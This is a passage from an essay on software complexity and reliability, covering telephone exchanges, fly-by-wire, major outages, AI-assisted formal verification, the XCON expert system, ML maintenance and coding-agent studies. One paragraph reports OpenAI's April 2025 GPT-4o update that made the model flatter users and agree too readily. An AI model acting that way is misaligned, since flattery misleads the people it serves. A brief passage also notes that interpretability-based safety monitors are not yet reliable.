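Bell's No. 1 ESS, the electronic telephone exchange that John Harr described at Garmisch, is a good test of error detection in practice. Its designers aimed for no more than two hours of downtime in 40 years, or three minutes a year. In the older electromechanical exchanges, a failed control unit only reduced the number of calls that could get through. The new exchange depended on one central processor, so a single failure could have cut off a whole town.

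Bell's engineers therefore duplicated every essential unit. *The No. 1 Electronic Switching System* (Ketchledge, 1965) explains that the exchange compared results and used redundant codes to find faults before they affected service, then switched to the spare unit and diagnosed the trouble automatically. The engineers also assumed that the programs would always contain errors, so audit routines kept searching memory for inconsistent records, such as a line marked busy with no call on it, and reset them. A caller might lose a connection, but the exchange kept running.

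The detection and recovery code also caused failures. W. N. Toy of Bell Labs reported in 1978 that faulty recovery accounted for 35% of the downtime caused by the processors, and mistakes by staff for another 30%. Hardware faults accounted for 20%, and other software faults for 15%.

The best figures for what telephone companies achieved cover the whole network. Richard Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, studied US outages between 1992 and 1994 and found an average availability of better than 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Most exchanges by then were newer designs than the No. 1 ESS, so this figure can't show whether the original model met its target, but it is close to the same standard. Software errors caused only about 2% of the downtime. Kuhn thought the built-in tests and recovery had been worth the complexity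 they added. He also credited loose coupling, which usually let people step in before a local fault spread, as Perrow would have predicted.

On 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's 114 long-distance switches reset itself after a minor fault and sent neighbouring switches a message that it was back in service. A mistake in a recent update made some of them crash if a second message arrived at the wrong moment. Those switches then reset themselves, sent out similar messages, and crashed others. About half the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed over the next nine hours. All the switches ran the same program, so having 114 of them gave little protection.

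Still, the basic design lasted a long time. McSorley and Freeman, writing for AT&T, describe how a team shut down the last 1A ESS, an improved version of the No. 1, in Odessa, Texas, in June 2017.

### Fly-by-wire aircraft

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 brought the method to mass-market airliners in 1988. It has several flight-control computers of two types, which use different processors and separately written software. It also has limited mechanical controls as a last resort.

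Fly-by-wire software has a very good safety record in airliners. Investigators don't appear to have blamed any fatal airliner crash on a coding error in it, but there have been close calls. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent bursts of wrong data about the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The flight-control computers were designed to filter out such errors but couldn't handle two bursts 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340.

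One such event in 28 million hours is an excellent result, but it is too little flying to show that a system meets a target of one in a billion hours. Even without the Qantas flight, 28 million hours would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one in nine million. Showing that the target had been met would take about three billion hours without an event. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century to fly that long, and the software would change many times before then. In November 2025 Airbus told the operators of about 6,000 A320-family aircraft to fix a flight-control computer because intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. For most of the aircraft, the fix was to go back to an earlier version of the software.

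Regulators therefore can't rely on measured failure rates when they approve an aircraft. They judge how the manufacturer specified, reviewed and tested its software, and manufacturers keep the most critical parts fairly simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse the reliability of a flight computer only if they design it for that purpose, with few interacting components. IBM had taken the opposite approach with the FAA's Advanced Automation System.

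In the worst recent failure of airliner software, the program did what its designers had specified. Boeing's 737 MAX is not fully fly-by-wire, but it had a program, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### Outages from a single fault

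On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to computers running its software. The update used 21 pieces of information, but the program that read it supplied only 20. As a result, the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows on about 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started, so somebody had to repair each one by hand.

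Two of the largest cloud outages of 2025 also began with small faults. On 20 October two automatic processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database that many other services needed. The disruption lasted about 15 hours, equal to 300 years of the downtime allowed for the No. 1 ESS. On 18 November a database change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, doubled the size of a configuration file. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit in a program that read it, and the program crashed. The program was written in Rust, but memory-safe languages like Rust only turn this kind of mistake into an orderly crash.

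None of these faults was hard to understand once found. They did so much damage because many organisations depended on the same program and, in CrowdStrike's case, because the company updated all its customers at once. If it had tried the update on 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would probably have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing updates in stages provides the same loose coupling that Kuhn credited in the telephone network, and it doesn't require better code.

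Widespread outages are also a poor measure of how reliable software has become. If a thousand companies each run their own computers and lose eight hours a year on different days, few people outside each company notice. If they all move to one cloud provider that is down for four hours a year, each company loses half as much time, but they lose it together and it makes the news. That is probably an improvement for a thousand online shops, but it may not be for a thousand hospitals in the same country, because patients can't go to another one during the outage.

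### Formal verification and its cost

A proof might establish very low failure rates where testing can't. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. A tester can try a payroll program on a million timesheets, but a proof can show that deductions never exceed gross pay on any timesheet. The people or programs that write the proof can make mistakes, but a small program called a *proof checker* goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

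In 1985 Parnas had never seen a proof of a program as long as 500 lines. The best-known advance on that came in 2009 with seL4, a *microkernel* (the innermost part of an operating system, kept as small as possible). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that its proof shows about 8,700 lines of C meet their specification exactly, for every input. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, verifying the 28 million lines of C in the Linux kernel would take about 64,000 person-years, nearly thirteen times the effort spent on OS/360. The real figure would probably be higher, because nobody designed Linux to be verified.

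In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He pointed out that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker rejects it and the model tries again. In the retry formula, *d* is almost exactly 1.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. The researchers started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input would crash the program, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs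 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests, with proofs that hold for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Claude thus produced about 900 times as much proof as seL4 needed, but it mostly proved a weaker property. A library that always gives the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy that property, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do.

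The following month, a more ambitious Google project, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), used a team of AI agents to verify the library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved, for example, that somebody who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read older messages. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code that actually runs. Parnas had warned that nobody should trust long, complicated proofs that only their author has read. That was a fair objection when people checked proofs by eye, but a proof checker can check these without anyone having to read them.

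### What a proof leaves out

Somebody still has to read the specification. The Signal proofs depend on a specification and a description of how the processor behaves, which the proof checker doesn't verify. Together these are about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's code, and a mistake in them could leave the proofs valid but worthless.

A proof also covers only the program and conditions it describes. The Anthropic proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a processor, so they leave out faults that arise when several tasks run at once. Another example is lean-zip, a file-compression program. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of an attempt to break it. In 105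 million runs, the program's own code showed no memory errors. But the tester found two bugs outside the proven part, one of them in the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

Many programs have no specification that they could be proved to meet. Python is one of the most widely used programming languages, but its manual leaves out many odd cases, and in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against the original. The agents have covered 16% of CPython and raised 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. This is a very good way to find bugs, but a specification copied from a program may contain the program's mistakes.

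AI systems can also write specifications, though less dependably than they write proofs, because no checker can test whether a specification matches what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, give an algebra example in which 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² is 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked for a formal version. The system wrote one in which *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they were supposed to mean.

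For a payroll program, people can usually settle such questions by asking the union, and they can correct the specification after the first wrong payslip. Boeing's engineers learned that the specification for MCAS was wrong only after aircraft had crashed. Proving that the code matched the specification would not have exposed the error, because the code did match it. Parnas had raised the same difficulty about SDI. AI has largely overcome his objection that proofs only work for tiny programs, but it can't predict which decoys an enemy will use in an attack.

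## Does AI avoid the problem by being trained instead of programmed?

The best-known AI products of the 1980s were *expert systems*, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Programmers extended them much like other software, by adding rules and changing old ones. The most famous expert system became harder and harder to extend, as all of them should have if Lanier was right about software.

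Digital Equipment Corporation built computers to order. A customer buying a VAX-11/780 in 1978 could choose from about 400 components, so nearly every order was different. Before the factory could assemble a computer, a technical editor had to spot missing parts and decide where about 90 components would go. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), Digital tried three times to automate this job with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University succeeded on the fourth attempt with a program he called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

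### How XCON's rules worked

McDermott described the program's first two years in *The Formative Years* (1981). A *working memory* held facts about the order and the partly finished layout. Each rule listed some conditions and the actions to take if they all held. On every cycle, the program compared all the rules with working memory, picked one whose conditions held, and carried out its actions. Those actions changed working memory, so different rules might apply on the next cycle. If two rules applied and one used all the other's facts plus more, the program chose the more specific rule, on the assumption that somebody had written it for a special case. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

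One of the rules had eight conditions. Roughly, the program switched to checking the panel space if it was placing modules, the chosen module connected terminals and had no panel space yet, and a suitable unit had enough free slots.

Programmers didn't have to specify the order in which the rules ran. They could add a rule anywhere, and it would take effect whenever its conditions held. This worked well at first. McDermott's prototype took three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. In 1980 his team added two unplanned functions with almost no change to the existing rules.

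Later counts come from Bobrow and colleagues, from *R1 And Beyond* by Stephen Polit, a Digital employee, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). The last three dates in the table are publication dates, so those counts may be somewhat older.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
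| December 1980 | 850 |
| Early 1985 | 2,500 |
| September 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The rewrite made the program a third smaller and slightly more capable. The team removed about 150 rules by merging duplicates, finding more general rules or simplifying the method. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in this kind of work, but that it left the rules convoluted. He expected to need at least one more rewrite.

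Most of the growth after that made the program more capable. Bobrow and colleagues report that about 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of computer, 15% dealt with new tasks, such as planning the floor layout, and nearly all the rest refined what the program already did. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders. But Soloway and colleagues found that about half the rules changed every year, which for 6,200 rules is about 12 changes every working day. They reported that the program still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change.

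### Why a new rule could break old ones

Suppose one rule puts a terminal board into the first free slot. A programmer adds a second rule that reserves a slot whenever the order includes a certain disk controller. The new rule uses more facts, so it runs first and reserves the last free slot. The terminal board now goes into another cabinet, which needs a longer cable that nobody ordered. The programmer never edited the rule for terminal boards, and the new rule doesn't refer to it.

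The best explanation of this problem is in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987), by Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, who maintained a different program in the same language, OPS5. Their program turned astronomers' proposals for the telescope into detailed instructions for planners. The paper points out that any rule may read or change any part of working memory, and that the order in which rules run depends on the data. A maintainer can't find out what a new rule affects by reading the code near it. If the rule deletes a fact, for example, it may disable every other rule that was waiting for that fact.

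They proposed measuring how tangled a program is by drawing an arrow from each rule to every rule that its actions might affect, then dividing the number of arrows by *n*², the maximum possible with *n* rules. XCON's growth from 250 to 6,200 rules raised that maximum from 62,500 to about 38 million. Nobody seems to have published the actual number for XCON, but it must have been far lower because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask.

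Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and gave another reason for it. Programmers often hadn't specified what a rule was supposed to do, so anyone changing it had to guess. Yen and his colleagues were promoting their own language, but Digital had reached much the same view. It designed a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and began rewriting XCON in it. Programmers now had to sort rules by the job they did, such as proposing a next step, rejecting one or carrying one out. According to Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, they also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Parnas had proposed dividing programs into modules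 this way in 1972, but XCON's original rule language had seemed not to need it.

### Did hand-written rules reach a ceiling?

XCON's development certainly slowed down. McDermott's first 750 rules took less than one person-year. The next 2,750 took more than 50 person-years, which is at most 55 net new rules per person-year. That figure understates the programmers' output because they were also rewriting old rules. If the program averaged 2,000 rules over six years and half changed each year, they rewrote about 6,000. Counting those brings the rate to about 175 new or rewritten rules per person-year, which is still less than a quarter of the early rate.

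Complexity is easier to blame here than in most of the government projects, because Digital had money and a strong reason to spend it, since a wrongly configured order delayed payment. In 1989 Digital's Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, who had been the project's sponsor, put the net return from XCON and related systems at more than $40 million a year. Inexperience did add to the cost at first, because Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over the program.

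Part of the burden was essential, though. Wright and colleagues built a configurator for AT&T's telephone equipment by another method, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. They could reduce the work each change required. Their language described products instead of listing steps, and it could detect many contradictions before anyone used the new information. They thought this had made maintenance much easier, though they were judging their own system. So configurators overcame XCON's difficulties, and XCON itself was still useful when Digital began to replace it.

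Hand-written rules did much worse as a way to build broadly capable AI. The most determined attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. According to Yuxi Liu's history, *Cyc* (2025), it reached about 30 million hand-entered statements after some 2,000 person-years of work. That is thousands of times the number of rules in XCON, so the limit wasn't how many rules people can write and store. But Cyc never acquired the general ability Lenat had hoped for. The field got that ability from systems that learn, so only the hand-written method stalled. Maintenance was only part of the reason it stalled, since rules also handled images, speech and ordinary language badly from the start.

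### What training changes

A *neural network* multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind. Training begins with random weights. For each batch of examples, the program measures the error *L* in the network's output and adjusts every weight *w* by the rule

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The last term is how fast the error rises as that weight increases, and *η* is a small step size. If raising a weight would increase the error, the program lowers the weight slightly. The same few lines of code do this whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. Practical methods refine the rule but still don't need separate code for each weight.

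Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training language models, shows how small the code can be. It defines a network in about 300 lines of Python and trains it in about 300 more. Those lines can reproduce GPT-2, the model OpenAI released in 2019, in any of its four sizes. Each layer has four square tables of weights for combining information from different words, and two tables four times as large for processing the result. If the layers are *d* numbers wide, that makes 4*d*² + 8*d*² weights. The model also stores *d* numbers for each of 50,257 word pieces and 1,024 positions in the text. With *n* layers, the total is therefore about

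12nd² + 51,281d

A programmer changes three settings to get from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest. The table also includes GPT-3, which has nearly the same design. The last column shows how often each model correctly guessed the final word of a passage in a standard test, as reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020).

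| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Final words guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million | 55% |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.56 billion | 63% |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 76% |

GPT-2 XL has about 2.6 million weights for each of nanoGPT's 600 lines. That line count excludes PyTorch, a far larger library that the code calls and other people maintain. Training GPT-3 also took more data, as well as software to spread the work over many processors. Even so, nobody wrote rules for guessing final words, either to reach 46% accuracy or to raise it to 76%.

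The gains do slow as models grow. Multiplying the number of weights by about 13 raised the score by 17 points, and multiplying it by another 112 raised the score by 13 points. But further gains require more computing power and data, not more of programmers' time.

By the definition used for the payroll program, a large network is extremely complex, since it has billions of parts and a change in one may affect any output. But nobody maintains the parts individually. In the upkeep model, each weight needs almost no upkeep, so billions of them don't use up the team's time. McDermott had to extract special cases from Digital's experts one mistake at a time, whereas a network gets them from its training data. So Lanier's premise that much better software means more complex software was wrong about the code people write by hand, much as Kurzweil had suggested in 2001. Lanier's rule about layers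 also failed, because neural networks changed enormously while running on Linux, and nobody had to rewrite Linux first.

### Changing anything changes everything

By 2015 Google was using learned models in many products, and its engineers had found that the models took a lot of work to maintain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) explained why and summed up the main problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

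A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a company trains a model to predict overtime from two imperfect sources, managers' forecasts and last year's records. Scale the numbers so that overtime has a variance of 1, and let the errors in the two sources be independent, with variances *a* and *b*. The most accurate weighted sum gives the forecasts a weight of

(1/a)/(1 + 1/a + 1/b)

and the records the same expression with 1/*b* on top. If *a* and *b* are both 1, each source gets a weight of 1/3. Now the managers improve their forecasts, and *a* falls to 1/4. After retraining, the forecasts have a weight of 2/3 and the records only 1/6. Nobody touched the records, but their influence on the prediction has halved, so any earlier test of how much a fault in them would matter is out of date. Information hiding doesn't help, because training deliberately takes every input into account when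 it sets each weight.

Fixing an error in the data can also make a model's predictions worse. If timesheets have always recorded 10% too few hours, the model learns to compensate. When somebody corrects the timesheets, its predictions become 11% too high until the team retrains it. In an ordinary program, a compiler or a test might catch a mismatch between two modules, but here the program runs normally and gives worse answers.

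Sculley and colleagues described another trap, in which a company switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the data. The model is still relying on the old numbers for some products when somebody deletes the code that supplies them a year later. They also estimated that the learning code might be 5% or less of a mature system. The rest collects data, converts it between formats and connects the parts, and it can decay like any other software.

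Later accounts suggest that these problems are common. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care and farming. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which an early problem with data caused trouble much later. The sample was small and came from difficult fields, so the figure may be lower elsewhere.

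OpenAI ran into the same kind of interaction in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update checked for flattery.

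### The software around the model

Large networks also need a lot of ordinary infrastructure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 processors, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted it from saved copies with little human help. As in the telephone exchange, detecting faults and recovering from them made up for parts that often failed.

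Faults that don't stop a system from running are harder to deal with. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a faulty server setting, occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

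A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word piece, and the third bug affected the software that picks from the likeliest ones. On one type of chip, two parts of this software used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which piece was likeliest, so the software sometimes dropped the best candidate. Anthropic's engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in the compiler. Whether that bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

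A maintainer of XCON would have recognised this kind of failure, in which an improvement in one place broke something elsewhere through a connection nobody had noticed. The models' weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the bugs produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, for privacy reasons. The company fixed the bugs within weeks, so they made Claude less reliable for a time but didn't prevent the company from building better models.

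### Knowing why a model gave an answer

When XCON put a board in the wrong cabinet, a maintainer could list the rules that had run and read them. They might not foresee what a new rule would do, but they could usually work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Somebody can list every weight in a neural network and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer, which is what researchers in *interpretability* try to find out.

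They have had some success with single answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum's rough size, another found its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's summary added that a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse.

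In December 2026 Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has proven difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team has shifted its focus from full explanations to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

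This resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but it hasn't slowed AI as they expected. Labs kept building more capable models without fully understanding the ones they already had, which supports Cannon's 2011 reply.

The lack of understanding does make models harder to correct. Digital's programmers could change one rule and then look for side effects. A laboratory that wants to change how its model behaves usually has to train it further, then test whether the behaviour has changed everywhere or only in situations like the training examples. In the same update, Lindsey wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. People no longer have to write a trained model's behaviour rule by rule, but they still have to maintain the software around it, and they often can't tell why it behaves as it does.

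## Are AI coding agents meeting a complexity limit of their own?

Training has replaced hand-written rules inside AI systems, but those systems now write a lot of ordinary code. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little human help. Its programs have modules, dependencies and bugs, just as human-written programs do. Lanier suggested in 2000 that non-human programmers might take the same shortcuts as people, and researchers can now check whether coding agents do.

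### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment at Anthropic in which he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. Each agent chose a task, created a file to mark it as taken, did the work, merged its changes and chose another. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

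Then progress slowed. Carlini wrote that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities", and that "new features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality." He tried hard to fix its remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. For example, starting Linux on an x86 processor requires some 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it leaves that step to GCC, a standard free compiler.

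XCON's maintainers had the same trouble with new rules. Complexity may be the cause here too, but the agents had also left the hardest jobs until last. To separate the two causes, someone would have to add the same feature to the compiler at 20,000 lines and at 100,000. Better testing helped, whatever the cause. When the agents began breaking old functions near the end of the project, Carlini set up continuous integration to catch such changes, although he still listed the problem among the compiler's limitations afterwards.

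The agents also had trouble dividing up the work, a problem Brooks would have recognised. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large job, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had compiled, so each agent could search a different set of files.

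How far the agents got depended on the model. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and its successor produced one that compiled Linux. The trouble at 100,000 lines was therefore at most a limit of the model being used. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

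### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Carlini had no human-written version of the compiler to compare with, so his experiment can't show whether the agents' own code was holding them back. Two groups of researchers have made that comparison on other programs.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,377 tasks from four standard benchmarks. Each task has a real program, a request to change it, and tests that show whether the change works. The researchers emptied the functions involved in the request and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the new version only if it passed all the existing tests and didn't already satisfy the request. An agent then carried out the request twice, once on the original human code and once on the agent-written version.

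The four models tested were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Agents completed fewer requests when they built on agents' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They completed more in three, and there was no difference in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of longer changes to professional software.

Some of these results depend on very few tasks. The researchers compared the models only on tasks that were usable for all four, and one benchmark had only 16 such tasks, so each one moves its result by about six points. Pooling all 406 shared tasks gives a steadier figure. Agents completed about 51% of requests on human code and 46% on agents' code, a drop of about 5.5 points. The drop was smallest for bug fixes, at about 4 points, and largest for restructuring, at about 8.

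Changes in how a rewritten function checks its inputs or handles errors predicted which version an agent would fail on, but the usual measures of complexity and length did not. Suppose a payroll function returns zero for someone with no timesheet, and an agent's version stops with an error instead. If no test covers this case, both versions pass, and the difference appears only when somebody adds a report on unpaid leave. Among tasks where an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, the odds that it succeeded on the human version were 1.83 times as high when the rewrite had made such a change (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). But an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures on agents' code to these changes, and Patel and colleagues could not explain most of the others.

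### Poor code or inherited failures?

An agent's earlier code could make its next task harder because it works but is awkward to extend, or because it never worked properly. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark designed to tell these two causes apart. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python programs.

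An agent attempted each second and third task twice, with the same tests both times. One attempt started from the code as the human developers had left it after the earlier tasks, and the other from the code with the agent's own earlier changes. The researchers ran five coding systems (Claude Code, OpenHands, SE-Agent, Mini-SWE-Agent and the simpler Agentless) with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The ten combinations produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at the 200 later tasks, with four pairs missing.

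Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because on the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Under a stricter standard, which also requires the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the gap was 14 points.

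Pan and colleagues then split the pairs according to whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests before the new task began. Both success columns below use the stricter standard.

| Agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
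| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

Pairs with inherited failures account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point gap. When the agent's code passed the earlier tests, there was no clear disadvantage. The difference was +2.7 points on the stricter standard (−0.5 to +6.1) after excluding 28 pairs in which the agent had already solved the new task or the researchers couldn't check whether it had. Pan and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to inherited failures rather than poor code.

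In one example, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from text. Its version lost the line endings and failed tests that the agent couldn't see. The next task called for something similar, so the agent copied its own faulty method and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it copied their method and succeeded.

Poor code and failed tests are less separate than the table suggests. Another agent had to update a scheduling program for a new version of Python. The developers had added one definition that covered the whole file, but the agent edited only the lines its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that developers added later relied on the shared definition, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. This is ordinary technical debt, which the earlier tests didn't reveal. Such cases must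 have been rare or balanced by others in which an agent's earlier work helped, since the average shows no clear loss. For the new task alone, though, the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 3.8 points.

The 14-point gap probably exaggerates what would happen in a company. The researchers carried every failed change forward as if somebody had accepted it, and in 28% of the inherited failures the agent had produced no valid change at all. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. Let *b* be the chance that a task which starts with every test passing ends with one failing, and *r* the chance that a task which starts with a failure ends with every test passing. Over a long sequence of tasks, the share of the time that the program passes all its tests settles at

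r/(r + b)

In SWE-Maintain, *b* was 43.4% and *r* was 1.9%, so if those rates continued, the program would pass all its tests only about 4% of the time. If agents could see the old tests and repaired half of the inherited failures, the share would be 54%. If a team instead rejected every change that fails a test, the program would always pass, and each task would take about 1.8 attempts on average if attempts are independent. An agent that misunderstands a task may fail repeatedly, so the real number would be higher. Still, the same agents could leave a program broken almost all the time or extend it at a bit over half speed, depending on whether somebody tests their changes before accepting them.

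The two groups disagree about whether agent-written code that passes its tests is harder for agents to build on than human code. Patel and colleagues found a drop of about 5.5 points, while Pan and colleagues found little or none. Patel's agents always had to change functions that an agent had just rewritten, whereas 55 of Pan's 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. Patel's team also used mostly older models. In both experiments, the models may have seen the developers' original code during training, which would make human code look easier to build on than it is.

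Neither experiment provides much evidence about large programs. Half of Pan's 50 programs had fewer than 1,744 lines, and the typical change was 17 lines long. Patel's experiment included some much larger programs but only one follow-up task for each. Neither group tested whether *people* find agents' code harder to extend.

### Duplicated code and technical debt

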